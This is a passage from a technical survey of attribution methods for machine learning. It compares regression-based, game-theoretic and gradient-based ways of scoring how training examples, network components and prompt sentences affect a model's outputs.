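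### Two redundant units

Suppose that either of two units is enough to produce the output, such as two sentences that state the same fact. The output is 1 if either unit is present and 0 if both are missing, so $F(K) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$.

The leave-one-out effect of each unit is $1 - 1 = 0$. The regression score is different. Adding unit 1 raises the output by 1 if unit 2 is absent, which has probability $q$, and does nothing otherwise. The average effect is therefore $q = 1-p$, and the full expansion is

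$$F(K)=(1-q^2)+q(x_1-p)+q(x_2-p)-(x_1-p)(x_2-p).$$

The pair coefficient is −1, and the minus sign marks the redundancy. The two single terms together contribute $2q^2\cdot pq = 2pq^3$ to the variance, and the pair term contributes $p^2q^2$. So the share of the variance that the best linear surrogate explains is

$$\frac{2pq^3}{2pq^3+p^2q^2}=\frac{2q}{2q+p}=\frac{2q}{1+q}.$$

| Inclusion rate $p$ | Score of each unit | Prediction with neither, one, both | Share of variance explained |
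|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01, 0.91, 1.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81, 0.91, 1.01 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.10 |

The true outputs are 0, 1 and 1 in every row. At $p = 0.9$, the surrogate is nearly right when at least one unit is present, which is 99% of the time, and badly wrong when both are missing. It is still the best linear fit, because the case that matters, with both units missing, is so rare.

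The scores greatly underestimate the effect of removing both redundant units together. Saunshi and colleagues show that the average effect of deleting a group from a random subset is $p$ times the sum of the group's scores, plus a correction that depends only on higher-order terms. For these two units at $p = 0.9$, the first term is $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, but the true average effect is 0.99.

Real training sets can behave like this. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, poisoned CIFAR-10 with 50 photographs carrying a small trigger pattern, so that networks mislabelled test images with the same trigger. They trained networks on random subsets of many sizes. The score of the wrong label stayed the same when up to half of the data was removed at random, then fell to zero as the subsets shrank from about 50% to 10% of the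 data. The leave-one-out effect of each poisoned photograph is therefore close to zero, even though the photographs together cause the error.

Lin and colleagues looked for the poisoned photographs by running a regression on subsets drawn at several inclusion rates. With about 12,500 networks and a filter against false positives, the regression flagged 54% of the poisoned photographs, and 97% of the photographs it flagged were poisoned.

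Ilyas and colleagues saw a related effect without any poisoning. For one CIFAR-10 test image, the datamodel fitted at an inclusion rate of 10% gave its largest scores to a set of near-duplicates that the datamodel fitted at 50% missed. They attribute this to large subsets nearly always containing enough similar training images that no single one appears to matter. They expect a high inclusion rate to work better for an unusual test image that depends on only a few training images, because small subsets omit so many training images at once that the regression spreads the effect over too many of them.

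Methods fitted at different inclusion rates measure different things, even with the same units and the same output function. A COAR score describes the effect of one filter in a network that is 90 or 95% intact, whereas a ContextCite score describes the effect of a sentence in a prompt with half of its sentences missing. If two filters compensate for each other, COAR will give both low scores, and its accuracy on random 5% ablations will barely suffer. A surrogate fitted at a lower inclusion rate is better suited to predicting what would happen if both were removed.

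### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Two other well-known scores come from game theory. Both start from the marginal contribution of a unit $i$ to a subset $K$ that does not contain it, $F(K\cup\{i\})-F(K)$. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) describes these two scores and the leave-one-out effect as averages of such contributions, differing only in how much weight each subset size gets.

- The leave-one-out effect uses a single subset, the one with all the other units.
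- The Banzhaf value gives every subset the same weight. Most subsets contain about half of the units, so these dominate the average.
- The Shapley value gives every size the same total weight, from the empty set to the full set.

The Banzhaf value is the regression score at $p = 1/2$, where all subsets are equally likely. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a short proof by checking that these values make the derivatives of the squared error zero.

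The Shapley value is the average of the regression scores over all inclusion rates:

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 w_i(p)\,dp .$$

Lin and colleagues prove this by drawing $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and then including each unit with probability $p$, which makes every subset size equally likely. Each of the two redundant units has a score of $1-p$, which averages to 1/2, so its Shapley value is 1/2. Its Banzhaf value is also 1/2, but the two values differ for larger groups. With $m$ interchangeable units, any one of which suffices, a unit matters only if the other $m-1$ are absent. Its score at rate $p$ is $(1-p)^{m-1}$, and its Shapley value is $1/m$.

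| Score of each unit | 2 units | 3 units | 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regression at $p=0.9$ | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.000000001 |
| Banzhaf (regression at $p=0.5$) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Shapley | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Regression at $p=0.1$ | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.39 |

When there are ten near-copies, each has such a small Banzhaf value that a LASSO penalty would probably remove all ten from the list. This may be why Ilyas and colleagues found near-duplicates at 10% but not at 50%.

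In every column, the Shapley values of the units add up to 1, the difference between having all the units and having none. This property is called efficiency. Every score in this family also meets three other conditions: a unit that always adds the same amount gets that amount, interchangeable units get equal scores, and the scores for a sum of two output functions are the sums of the separate scores. The Shapley value is the only score that meets all four conditions.

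Efficiency matters if the scores are used to divide something, such as a payment among people who supplied data, but much less if they are used to predict removals. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) describes the Shapley value as a least-squares fit too, but one with special weights on the subsets and a constraint that the scores add up to the value of the full set. A regression without that constraint will predict random removals at least as well, provided the errors are weighted the same way.

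The Banzhaf and Shapley values also use different terms of the expansion at $p = 1/2$. By the conversion formulas in *ProxySPEX*, a unit's Banzhaf value depends only on the term for that unit alone, whereas its Shapley value also includes a share of every term that contains the unit and has an odd number of units. A Shapley value therefore includes interactions among three or five units, and one can't tell from the value alone how much they contributed.

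Wang and Jia prefer the Banzhaf value for training data because it is more robust to noise. They estimated values for 20 CIFAR-10 photographs, five of them mislabelled, in five training runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out effects and 0.038 for Shapley values, so the rankings were almost entirely noise. They prove that, of all the scores in this family, the Banzhaf value allows the largest disturbance to the outputs before two clearly different units swap ranks.

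This worst-case result measures the disturbance by its total size over all subsets, regardless of which subsets are noisy in practice. That suits a score that weights all subsets equally. The result is a good reason to use the Banzhaf value when training noise is the main problem, but it doesn't make $p = 1/2$ the right rate for studying small removals or ten near-copies. The argument is weaker for components and prompts, where there is no training noise.

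### Why a linear fit is plausible

The theorem implies that the best linear surrogate omits the pair terms and all higher-order terms, but it doesn't determine how large those terms are. Ilyas and colleagues wrote that they had very little justification for expecting a linear datamodel to work, and they left open why it does.

Saunshi and colleagues offer an explanation based on noise stability, a measure of how similar the outputs are for two overlapping subsets. Draw a random subset $K$. Then make a second subset $K'$ by going through the units one at a time: with probability $\rho$ copy the unit's status from $K$, and otherwise draw it afresh. Each unit in a group of size $|T|$ keeps a link between the two subsets with strength $\rho$, so the group's term shrinks by a factor of $\rho^{|T|}$:

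$$h(\rho)=\mathbb{E}[F(K)F(K')]=\sum_T \rho^{|T|}\,I_T^2\,(pq)^{|T|}.$$

Large groups fade fastest. If $\rho$ is small and the outputs still agree, the higher terms must be small. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[F^2]$ gives the normalised stability $\bar h(\rho)$. Since every higher term shrinks by at least $\rho^2$, a fraction $R$ of squared weight in those terms forces $\bar h(\rho)\le 1-(1-\rho^2)R$, and therefore

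$$R\le\frac{1-\bar h(\rho)}{1-\rho^2}.$$

For example, a stability of 0.95 at $\rho = 0.1$ means the higher terms make up at most about 5% of the total. High stability is plausible for training data because two random halves of a large dataset should produce networks that behave alike on most test images.

The researchers tested this on a pool of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, training each network on about half of them. For each of three values of $\rho$, they drew 600 pairs of subsets and trained ten networks on every subset, for a total of 12,000 networks per value. They estimated the weight of the higher terms without fitting a datamodel. The stability is a polynomial in $\rho$. Its constant coefficient is the squared weight of the constant term, and its linear coefficient is the total squared weight of the single terms. Subtracting both from the total leaves the squared weight of the higher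 terms. The number of networks this method needs for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of training examples, whereas an ordinary regression may need a number of networks proportional to the number of examples.

For almost half of 1,000 test images, higher terms made up less than 10% of the total. The fit was best for images that the networks classified confidently, whether rightly or wrongly, and worst for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero.

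These percentages understate the higher terms' share of the variance, because the total includes the constant term. Suppose an image has an average margin of 5 and a variance of 1 across subsets. The total is then $5^2 + 1 = 26$, so the higher terms can't exceed 4% of it even if single photographs explain none of the variation. For the two redundant units at $p = 0.9$, the pair term is 0.8% of the total but 82% of the variance.

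The same arithmetic explains at least part of the decision-boundary result. When the average margin is near zero, the constant adds almost nothing to the total, so the higher terms make up a larger share of it. Saunshi and colleagues leave the reason for the pattern to later work. Borderline images may also depend on more complicated combinations of photographs, but one would have to divide by the variance to find out.

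The choice of output function may also explain the good fits. Suppose the probability of the correct label is an S-shaped function of how many related photographs are in the training set. Once there are plenty, the probability levels off near 1, so removing one photograph has almost no effect, while removing most of them changes the answer. Saunshi and colleagues prove that in the extreme case of a sharp threshold, a group's effect can exceed the sum of its members' effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size. If the S-curve is logistic, however, the log-odds are exactly linear in the number of related photographs, so the scores add up exactly. This is a reason to fit margins and log-odds rather than probabilities, and it applies to components and prompts as well. But it depends on the S-curve being a fair description, and two sentences that state the same fact may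 remain redundant on any scale.

Noise stability should be harder to rely on for components, because setting random filters to zero can break a network that would still work if random photographs were deleted from its training set. The bound holds for any set function, so one could test this by measuring $h(\rho)$ for components or prompts.

### Eight input methods and the choice of neighbourhood

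Research on input attribution reached a similar conclusion. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods fit a linear surrogate to the model near the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use (the distribution of altered inputs over which the surrogate should be accurate) and in how they measure error.

| Method | How the input varies | What the surrogate matches |
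|---|---|---|
| LIME, KernelSHAP | random subsets of features, with different weights on the subset sizes | output |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time | output |
| C-LIME | added Gaussian noise | output |
| SmoothGrad | added Gaussian noise | gradient |
| Vanilla Gradients | added Gaussian noise, in the limit of none | gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | the whole input scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1 | gradient |
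| Gradient × Input | the same, with the factor close to 1 | gradient |

KernelSHAP weights the altered inputs so that the resulting scores are Shapley values. Two of these methods can disagree about an input and both be correct, because they approximate the model over different sets of altered inputs.

Han and colleagues turn this into a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $\mathcal G$ be the class of permitted surrogates, and let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any of them can achieve over all inputs:

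$$d=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f,g,x),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of surrogate $g$ for model $f$ at $x$. Then for any surrogate, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least $d$. The proof is short. The surrogate belongs to $\mathcal G$, so its worst error over all inputs can't be below the minimum for the class. Find an input where that worst error occurs, and choose a neighbourhood that contains it.

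In an experiment on World Health Organization data, researchers trained a neural network to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features. Each method ranked the features for 100 test cases, and the researchers then disturbed the features it ranked lowest. If the ranking is good, this should barely change the prediction. Which methods did best depended on the type of disturbance. When the researchers replaced the features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. Results on a set of home-loan records were similar.

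The proof assumes nothing about the loss, the class of surrogates or the first neighbourhood, so the theorem also holds for training data and components once we replace altered inputs with subsets of units. In the example with two redundant units, every linear surrogate, and so every set of scores, is off by at least 0.25 on at least one subset. The surrogate fitted at $p = 0.5$ achieves this minimum, while the one fitted at $p = 0.9$ is off by 0.81 when both units are missing.

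However, the theorem is weak. It guarantees only one bad neighbourhood, which might be a single subset that nobody will ever try, such as a training set of three photographs. It also guarantees nothing if the function is linear, because $d$ is then zero. In addition, the four gradient-based methods need a quantity that can vary continuously. One can give a training example a fractional weight or scale a component's output, but there is no obvious way to remove 30% of a sentence.

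The expansion of a set function gives more detail than the theorem does. Marichal and Mathonet derive how the coefficients change with the inclusion rate. For a score, the formula begins

$$w_i(p')=w_i(p)+(p'-p)\sum_{j\neq i} I_{\{i,j\}}+\dots,$$

where the pair coefficients are those at rate $p$ and the remaining terms involve groups of three or more. Without interactions, the score of a unit is the same at every inclusion rate. If it changes from one rate to another by more than estimation error, the unit takes part in some interaction. Comparing two fits is therefore a cheap check for interactions, though a unit that is redundant with one partner and complementary to another could still pass it.

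Interactions also depend on the rate. Marichal and Mathonet give the example of a majority vote among three units, which outputs 1 if at least two are present. The pair coefficient for any two of them is $1-2p$. At $p = 0.9$ it is −0.8 because the third unit is usually present, so either of the other two completes the majority and the two are largely redundant. At $p = 0.1$ it is +0.8 because the third unit is usually missing, so both of the others are needed. At $p = 0.5$ it is zero, so a search for interacting pairs at that rate would find none.

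## Which cheaper estimators carry over from one kind to another?

Fitting a surrogate to random removals works for all three kinds of unit, but it took anywhere from 32 forward passes for a prompt to 300,000 training runs for CIFAR-10. Researchers have found many ways to get scores with less compute. Several of these shortcuts exist under different names in two or three of the fields, and Zhang and colleagues base much of their case for unification on this overlap.

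They sort the methods by technique. Perturbation methods remove or alter units and record how the output changes. Gradient methods use derivatives. Linear approximation methods, such as LIME, datamodels and COAR, fit a linear surrogate. The table is a shortened version of theirs, with a dash where they list no method.

| Technique | Inputs | Training data | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation: remove and measure | Occlusion | leave-one-out | causal tracing |
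| Perturbation: Shapley values | KernelSHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Perturbation: other game-theoretic values | five methods | Data Banzhaf | – |
| Perturbation: learned masks | two methods | – | subnetwork pruning |
| Gradient: first derivatives | Gradient × Input | GradDot | attribution patching |
| Gradient: second derivatives | Integrated Hessians | influence functions | – |
| Gradient: derivatives along a path | Integrated Gradients | TracIn | attribution path patching |
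| Linear approximation | LIME | datamodels, TRAK | COAR |

In causal tracing, also known as activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a corrupted input, restores one component's activations (the numbers it outputs during a forward pass) to their values from the clean input, and measures how much of the original output comes back. Learning a mask means giving every unit a number between 0 and 1 and adjusting these numbers by gradient descent. TracIn multiplies the gradients of a training example and a test example at successive points in training and adds up the products.

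Two of the three gaps that Zhang and colleagues treat as openings for research are less promising than they look. The first is largely a matter of labelling. Regression on random subsets recovers a Banzhaf value for whatever inclusion rate the subsets have, so COAR's scores are already approximate Banzhaf values for components, at inclusion rates of 90 and 95%.

The row for second derivatives combines two different uses. Integrated Hessians takes second derivatives of the output with respect to pairs of inputs to measure their interactions. Influence functions use second derivatives of the training loss to estimate where the parameters would settle if the data changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest trying second derivatives on components. That makes sense for measuring interactions, but estimating retrained parameters has no counterpart there, because ablating a component involves no retraining.

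The "paths" in the next row also differ. Integrated Gradients follows a path from a blank input to the real one, TracIn follows training from start to finish, and path patching follows connections inside the network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe such parallels as high-level ideas rather than specific algorithms.

Zhang and colleagues also discuss the view that the three fields do better apart. Each has its own purpose, and its methods compete with different alternatives: data scores with other ways of choosing a small training set, component scores with other ways of pruning a network, and input scores with models simple enough to read directly. All three fields use gradients, but for different purposes. Zhang and colleagues reply that unification inspires new methods. A fair test would check whether an estimator that predicts the effects of removal well for one kind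 of unit also does so for another.

### One first-order formula

Suppose every unit has a dial $u_i$ that turns from 1 (kept) to 0 (removed), and the output $F(u)$ changes smoothly as the dials turn. For a set $R$ of removed units, the first-order Taylor expansion around the full set predicts

$$F(N\setminus R)\approx F(N)-\sum_{i\in R}\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_i}\bigg|_{u=(1,\dots,1)} .$$

The derivative is therefore an attribution score, and the prediction is still a sum of scores. One backward pass applies the chain rule from the output and computes all the derivatives at once, whereas leave-one-out needs a separate counterfactual for every unit.

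The formula for the score depends on what the dial controls:

- **Inputs.** The dial moves a feature from a baseline value $x_i'$ to its actual value $x_i$. The score is $(x_i-x_i')\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is Gradient × Input when the baseline is zero.
- **Components.** The dial moves an activation from a replacement value $h_i'$ to its actual value $h_i$. The score is $(h_i-h_i')\,\partial f/\partial h_i$. This is attribution patching, which approximates activation patching with two forward passes and one backward pass in total. (Zhang and colleagues describe a version that takes the derivative with the replacement values in place.) For an ablation that sets a parameter $\theta_j$ to zero, the score is $\theta_j\,\partial f/\partial\theta_j$.
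- **Training data.** The dial multiplies an example's loss during training. The score is $\sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_j}\,\frac{\partial\theta_j}{\partial u_i}$, a sum over all the trained parameters.

The first factor in the data score, $\partial f/\partial\theta_j$, also appears in the component score for zeroed parameters. The second factor makes the data score hard to estimate. It describes how each trained parameter would have changed with a different weight on example $i$, so it depends on the whole training run.

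A derivative gives the slope at the full set, whereas removing a unit lowers its variable from 1 to 0. For two redundant units with $F = u_1+u_2-u_1u_2$, the derivative with respect to $u_1$ is $1-u_2$. This is zero when both units are present, so the first-order score misses the redundancy, as leave-one-out does.

Integrated Gradients addresses this by averaging the derivative along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

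$$w_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt .$$

These scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In the example, both dials equal $t$ along the line, so the derivative is $1-t$ and its average is 1/2, which is also the unit's Shapley value. The two match exactly because this $F$ is a sum of products of dials. A real network can behave quite differently on a half-faded image, so the two scores need not agree in practice.

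### Derivatives through training

Influence functions avoid differentiating through training by assuming that training finds the exact minimum of the weighted loss $\sum_i u_i\ell_i(\theta)$. The gradient is zero there, so $\sum_i u_i\nabla\ell_i(\theta)=0$. Differentiating this equation with respect to $u_i$ gives $\nabla\ell_i+H\,\frac{d\theta}{du_i}=0$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss, its matrix of second derivatives. Therefore

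$$\frac{d\theta}{du_i}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i ,\qquad w_i=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i .$$

The formula requires only the trained model, with no record of how training went. A made-up example with one parameter shows how much that can matter. The parameter $\theta$ starts at 0, and the two training examples have losses $\frac12(\theta-2)^2$ and $\frac12(\theta-4)^2$. Training consists of one gradient step on the first example and then one on the second, with a step size of 0.5. After the first step $\theta=u_1$, and after the second

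$$\theta=u_1+0.5\,u_2(4-u_1)=u_1+2u_2-0.5\,u_1u_2 .$$

With both examples, $\theta$ ends at 2.5. The derivatives are 0.5 for the first example and 1.5 for the second, which exactly predict that $\theta$ ends at 2 without the first and at 1 without the second. The influence function instead assumes that training reached the minimum at $\theta=3$. It gives the first example a score of −0.5, meaning that $\theta$ should rise without it. The sign is wrong for this training run, but it would be right if training had run to the end, because removing the first example would then have moved $\theta$ to 4.

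Deep networks have the same problem on a larger scale. Training usually stops before reaching a minimum, and the loss has no single minimum. The Hessian of a network with ten million parameters also has $10^{14}$ entries, so some methods omit or approximate it. GradDot omits it and takes the dot product of the two gradients. EK-FAC uses a structured approximation, which researchers have applied to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. TRAK treats the network as linear in its parameters, which makes the training problem convex. It then compresses each example's gradient by random projection and averages the scores over several trained models.

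*MAGIC* differentiates through the training steps, so it doesn't need to assume that the model is at a minimum. It works backwards from the final model. At every step it computes how much the examples in the batch contributed to the final output through that step, then passes the derivative to the previous step. In the toy example, the second training example gets its 1.5 at the last step. That step undoes half of any earlier shift in $\theta$, so the derivative halves on the way back and the first example gets $0.5\times1=0.5$.

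This requires the state of the model at every step, in reverse order. Storing all the states would take too much memory, so the algorithm stores a few and recomputes the rest. For $T$ training steps it needs roughly $T\log T$ extra steps and keeps about $\log T$ states. In practice, scoring one test example takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

MAGIC predicted a ResNet-9's loss on each CIFAR-10 test image after a random 1% of the training images were removed. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC also got the size of the changes right, whereas TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions had the wrong order of magnitude.

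Part of this gap arises because the test uses the single-model setting, with all training randomness fixed, whereas TRAK averages over several models and so describes a typical training run. But a method that captured the typical effect of data on Gemma-2B should still have beaten random guessing.

MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in output. *MAGIC* reports that many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, and that finding a variant that does can take work. One workaround is to treat the model after a few hundred training steps as a fixed starting point, but the data used in those steps then gets no scores. In *MathaMAGICal*, the derivatives grew roughly 90-fold per thousand steps, which looks like a failure of the same condition.

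### Why gradients did poorly on components

Gradient methods did not do well on components in the tests by Shah and colleagues, even though the component derivative is the easy one to compute. One of the gradient baselines was the score for zeroed parameters derived above. They compare it to attribution patching, with parameters in place of activations, and describe it as an approximation to leave-one-out.

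On the ImageNet ResNet-50, exact leave-one-out reaches a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.65 for COAR. The gap arises because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each filter from an otherwise intact network, then uses those effects to predict the behavior of a network with 1,136 filters missing. A perfect derivative-based approximation of leave-one-out would also reach 0.34, so error in the gradient estimator explains only its shortfall below that figure.

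The size of the removal matters for training data too. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, MAGIC's LDS for a CIFAR-10 network fell from 0.91 with 1% of the photographs removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, it stayed above 0.99 in both cases. The percentage removed is a poor guide by itself because accuracy depends on how far the removal moves the model from the point where the derivative was computed. In a short fine-tuning run with a low learning rate, removing data probably doesn't move the model far.

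A cleaner experiment would compare gradient scores, exact leave-one-out and regression on ablations of one, ten and a hundred filters. With one filter ablated, any difference between the gradient score and leave-one-out would be estimator error. COAR did best at every ablation size that Shah and colleagues plotted, so they didn't test sizes small enough to separate the two explanations.

### Many predictions from a few backward passes

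MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every prediction, so explaining 500 predictions takes a lot of compute. TRAK and EK-FAC are 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single CIFAR-10 test image, but their running time hardly grows with the number of images. MAGE and SPELL, the two methods in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, approximate MAGIC's scores using fewer backward passes than there are predictions.

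The scores for prediction $q$ are $Y_q=v_q^{\top}J$, where $v_q$ contains the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the trained parameters, and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of those parameters with respect to the example weights. Computing all of $J$ for CIFAR-10 would take 50,000 passes through training, one for each photograph. But a single backward pass computes $v^{\top}J$ for any vector $v$, including a weighted sum of several $v_q$. Because differentiation is linear, the result is the same weighted sum of the score vectors $Y_q$.

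Both methods measure a small number of mixes and estimate every $Y_q$ as the closest combination of them. Finding that combination requires the inner product of each unknown $Y_q$ with each measured mix $m$, which equals $v_q^{\top}Jm$. Sam Gunn observed in 2026 that one extra pass, running forwards through training, computes $Jm$ for all predictions together.

MAGE and SPELL use different mixes because they have different objectives. MAGE is designed to minimise the total squared error over all the scores. SPELL is designed to maximise the average LDS, which counts every prediction equally, so it first rescales the predictions to a similar size.

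Across 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the lengths of the score vectors spanned 8.6 orders of magnitude, and a quarter of the images accounted for 99.2% of the total squared length. With 500 backward passes, MAGE's relative error was 0.0045 over the whole table of scores but averaged 0.447 per image, because it recovered the large vectors almost perfectly and little of the small ones. On the quarter of images with the smallest vectors, MAGE's LDS was 0.35, compared with 0.59 for SPELL and 0.88 for MAGIC. One can identify these images in advance from the lengths of the $v_q$, which are quick to compute and have nearly the same ranking as the lengths of the score vectors.

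The savings for 500 predictions, with 1% of the data removed, were as follows:

| Backward passes | Method | LDS on CIFAR-10 | LDS on children's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | random mixes | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 50 | SPELL | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | SPELL | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 | MAGIC | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Using a fifth of the backward passes gives about half the accuracy, and every backward pass also needs a forward pass, so the trade-off is only modestly favorable. The score of 0.34 with 50 passes is higher than the 0.25 that older methods achieved in MAGIC's CIFAR-10 test, although the two experiments used different training runs.

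Mixing works because all the predictions share $J$. Component and input scores for different prompts have no such common factor, since each prompt has its own forward pass. Several outputs for a single prompt have a common factor, but a backward pass through the network takes so little compute that mixing would save little.

### Learning the scores from attention

ContextCite fits a new surrogate for every response. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, fit one surrogate and reuse it. Their method, AT2, relies on numbers that a transformer computes anyway. For every token it processes, an attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights determine how much information it takes from each. Since a plain average over all heads is unreliable, AT2 gives each head its own coefficient:

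$$w_s=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s).$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to source $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response. AT2 learns only the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$. Cohen-Wang and colleagues choose them so that sums of scores predict the results of random deletions across many prompts.

Training AT2 took 64,000 forward passes, with 32 ablations for each of 2,000 prompts. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes per response, so AT2 uses less compute overall after about 2,000 responses.

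On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 predicted the effects of deletions about as well as surrogates fitted separately to each response using many ablations. The same was true of a DeepSeek reasoning model, where the sources included the model's own intermediate reasoning. Coefficients learned from a general collection of prompts worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand. They also worked for whole sentences, even though they were learned by deleting individual tokens.

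AT2 also outperformed a gradient baseline, but that comparison does not test the first-order formula. The baseline sums the absolute values of the gradient, so it ignores whether deleting a token would raise or lower the output and how far the deletion would move the input.

### Cheaper leave-one-out for prompts

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, still estimate the leave-one-out effect, but with less computation. Their main target model was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Their simplest method reuses the computation for all the text before the deleted sentence, since the deletion doesn't affect it. In theory this halves the computation, and in practice it was about 1.6 times faster, with almost no change in the scores.

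Hierarchical search also reduces computation. It deletes whole paragraphs first, keeps only those with the largest effects, and then scores the sentences inside them. This assumes that a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects. The correlation between the two was 0.97 on HotpotQA, but a few large values probably dominate that figure because most paragraphs there are irrelevant to the question. If two paragraphs stated the same fact, the search could discard both, because deleting only one would leave the fact in the other.

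The third way to reduce compute is to replace the large model with a small one from the same family. The small model only computes how probable the large model's response would be after each deletion. Leave-one-out effects from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. The small model can also select sentences for the large model to rescore. In one test, the 8-billion-parameter model's top ten sentences included 85% of those with unusually large effects on the large model.

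Together these savings made attribution more than 300 times faster. At every level of compute, AttriBoT found the sentences with the largest leave-one-out effects at least as well as the alternatives did. The alternatives Liu and colleagues tested included ContextCite, which is not designed to estimate leave-one-out effects, so the test favours AttriBoT.

### Learned masks for components and weights

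Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, return to learned masks. Earlier versions typically learn a mask for one level of sparsity, so a researcher who wants to compare several has to train several masks. The new method, MAttr, draws a different number $k$ of components to keep at every training step. Each component has a score $S_i$, and its mask value is

$$\alpha_i=\sigma(S_i+c_k),$$

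where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, and $c_k$ is the constant that makes all the mask values add up to $k$. The component's activation becomes a blend: a share $\alpha_i$ of its normal value, and the rest from a run on a different prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps giving its original answer. A larger $k$ raises all the mask values together, so the smaller selections nest inside the larger ones like Russian dolls.

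MAttr is closely related to Integrated Gradients. Before training, all the scores are zero, so with $n$ components every mask value is $k/n$. This puts the model on the straight line between the two runs, and drawing $k$ at random amounts to drawing a random point on that line. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected result of the first training step is a version of the Integrated Gradients scores, shifted to average zero. Later steps improve on these scores because they take derivatives with the apparently unimportant components already mostly replaced.

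On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well methods find the components behind a task, MAttr averaged 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked components, in fractions from 0.1% to 100%, and measures how strongly the reduced model favors the right answer relative to the intact model. Matching the intact model at every size would give a score of about 1, so 5.6 means that the reduced models favored the right answer much more strongly than the intact model did.

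Arora and colleagues point out that this measure has no upper limit and that large selections dominate it. They therefore added a second measure that gives more weight to small selections and is based on how often the reduced model still favors the right answer. On that measure, MAttr was ahead of Integrated Gradients for some types of component and close behind it for others.

In the same experiments, the weaker gradient methods disagreed with MAttr about MLP blocks, the layers that process each token separately, but not about attention heads. Exact patching of one component at a time largely agreed with MAttr, as did averaging derivatives along the line between the two runs. The weaker methods therefore seem to fail here because they use the derivative at a single point, whereas in COAR's tests much of the problem was the size of the removal.

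The same algorithm can score weights by comparing two versions of a model instead of two prompts. Arora and colleagues used it to find which weight changes from fine-tuning were responsible for one trained behaviour. In an 8-billion-parameter model, reversing 1% of the changes removed the behaviour, with mostly small losses on tests of other abilities.

### Which shortcuts have transferred

Proxy models have the strongest case for working on more than one kind of unit. Liu and colleagues measured how well small models stand in for large ones on prompts, and *Small-to-Large Generalization* found similar agreement between small and large models for training data. Proxy models don't extend to components in any obvious way, because a given attention head in a large model has no particular counterpart in a small one.

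The first-order formula applies to all three kinds, but being accurate for one doesn't make it accurate for another. It is excellent for small removals of training data, provided that the derivative is taken through training. For components, it did worse than exact leave-one-out, which itself predicted the effects of large ablations poorly. For deleted sentences, the comparisons with AT2 and AttriBoT used only the size of the gradient, so they don't show how accurate the formula is.

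Learned masks work for components and have a longer history for inputs, but there is still no equivalent for training data. MAGIC's derivatives would make one possible. At three to five training runs per derivative, the 5,000 steps that Arora and colleagues used in their extended tests would take as much compute as 15,000 to 25,000 training runs, far fewer than the 300,000 used for the main CIFAR-10 datamodels. However, the result would be a single ranking of the photographs for one objective, and the method would work only if training remained smooth when photographs are given partial weights.

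Arora and colleagues also propose a learned function that would compute component scores for a particular prompt from the model's representations. This would be a counterpart to AT2 for components, but so far it is only a suggestion.

AT2 needs attention weights, AttriBoT's caching needs text that comes before the deletion, and SPELL needs many predictions that share one training run. Each saves computation by using something that the other kinds of unit lack, which gives some support to the view that the fields should stay separate.

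## When do individual scores fail to add up?

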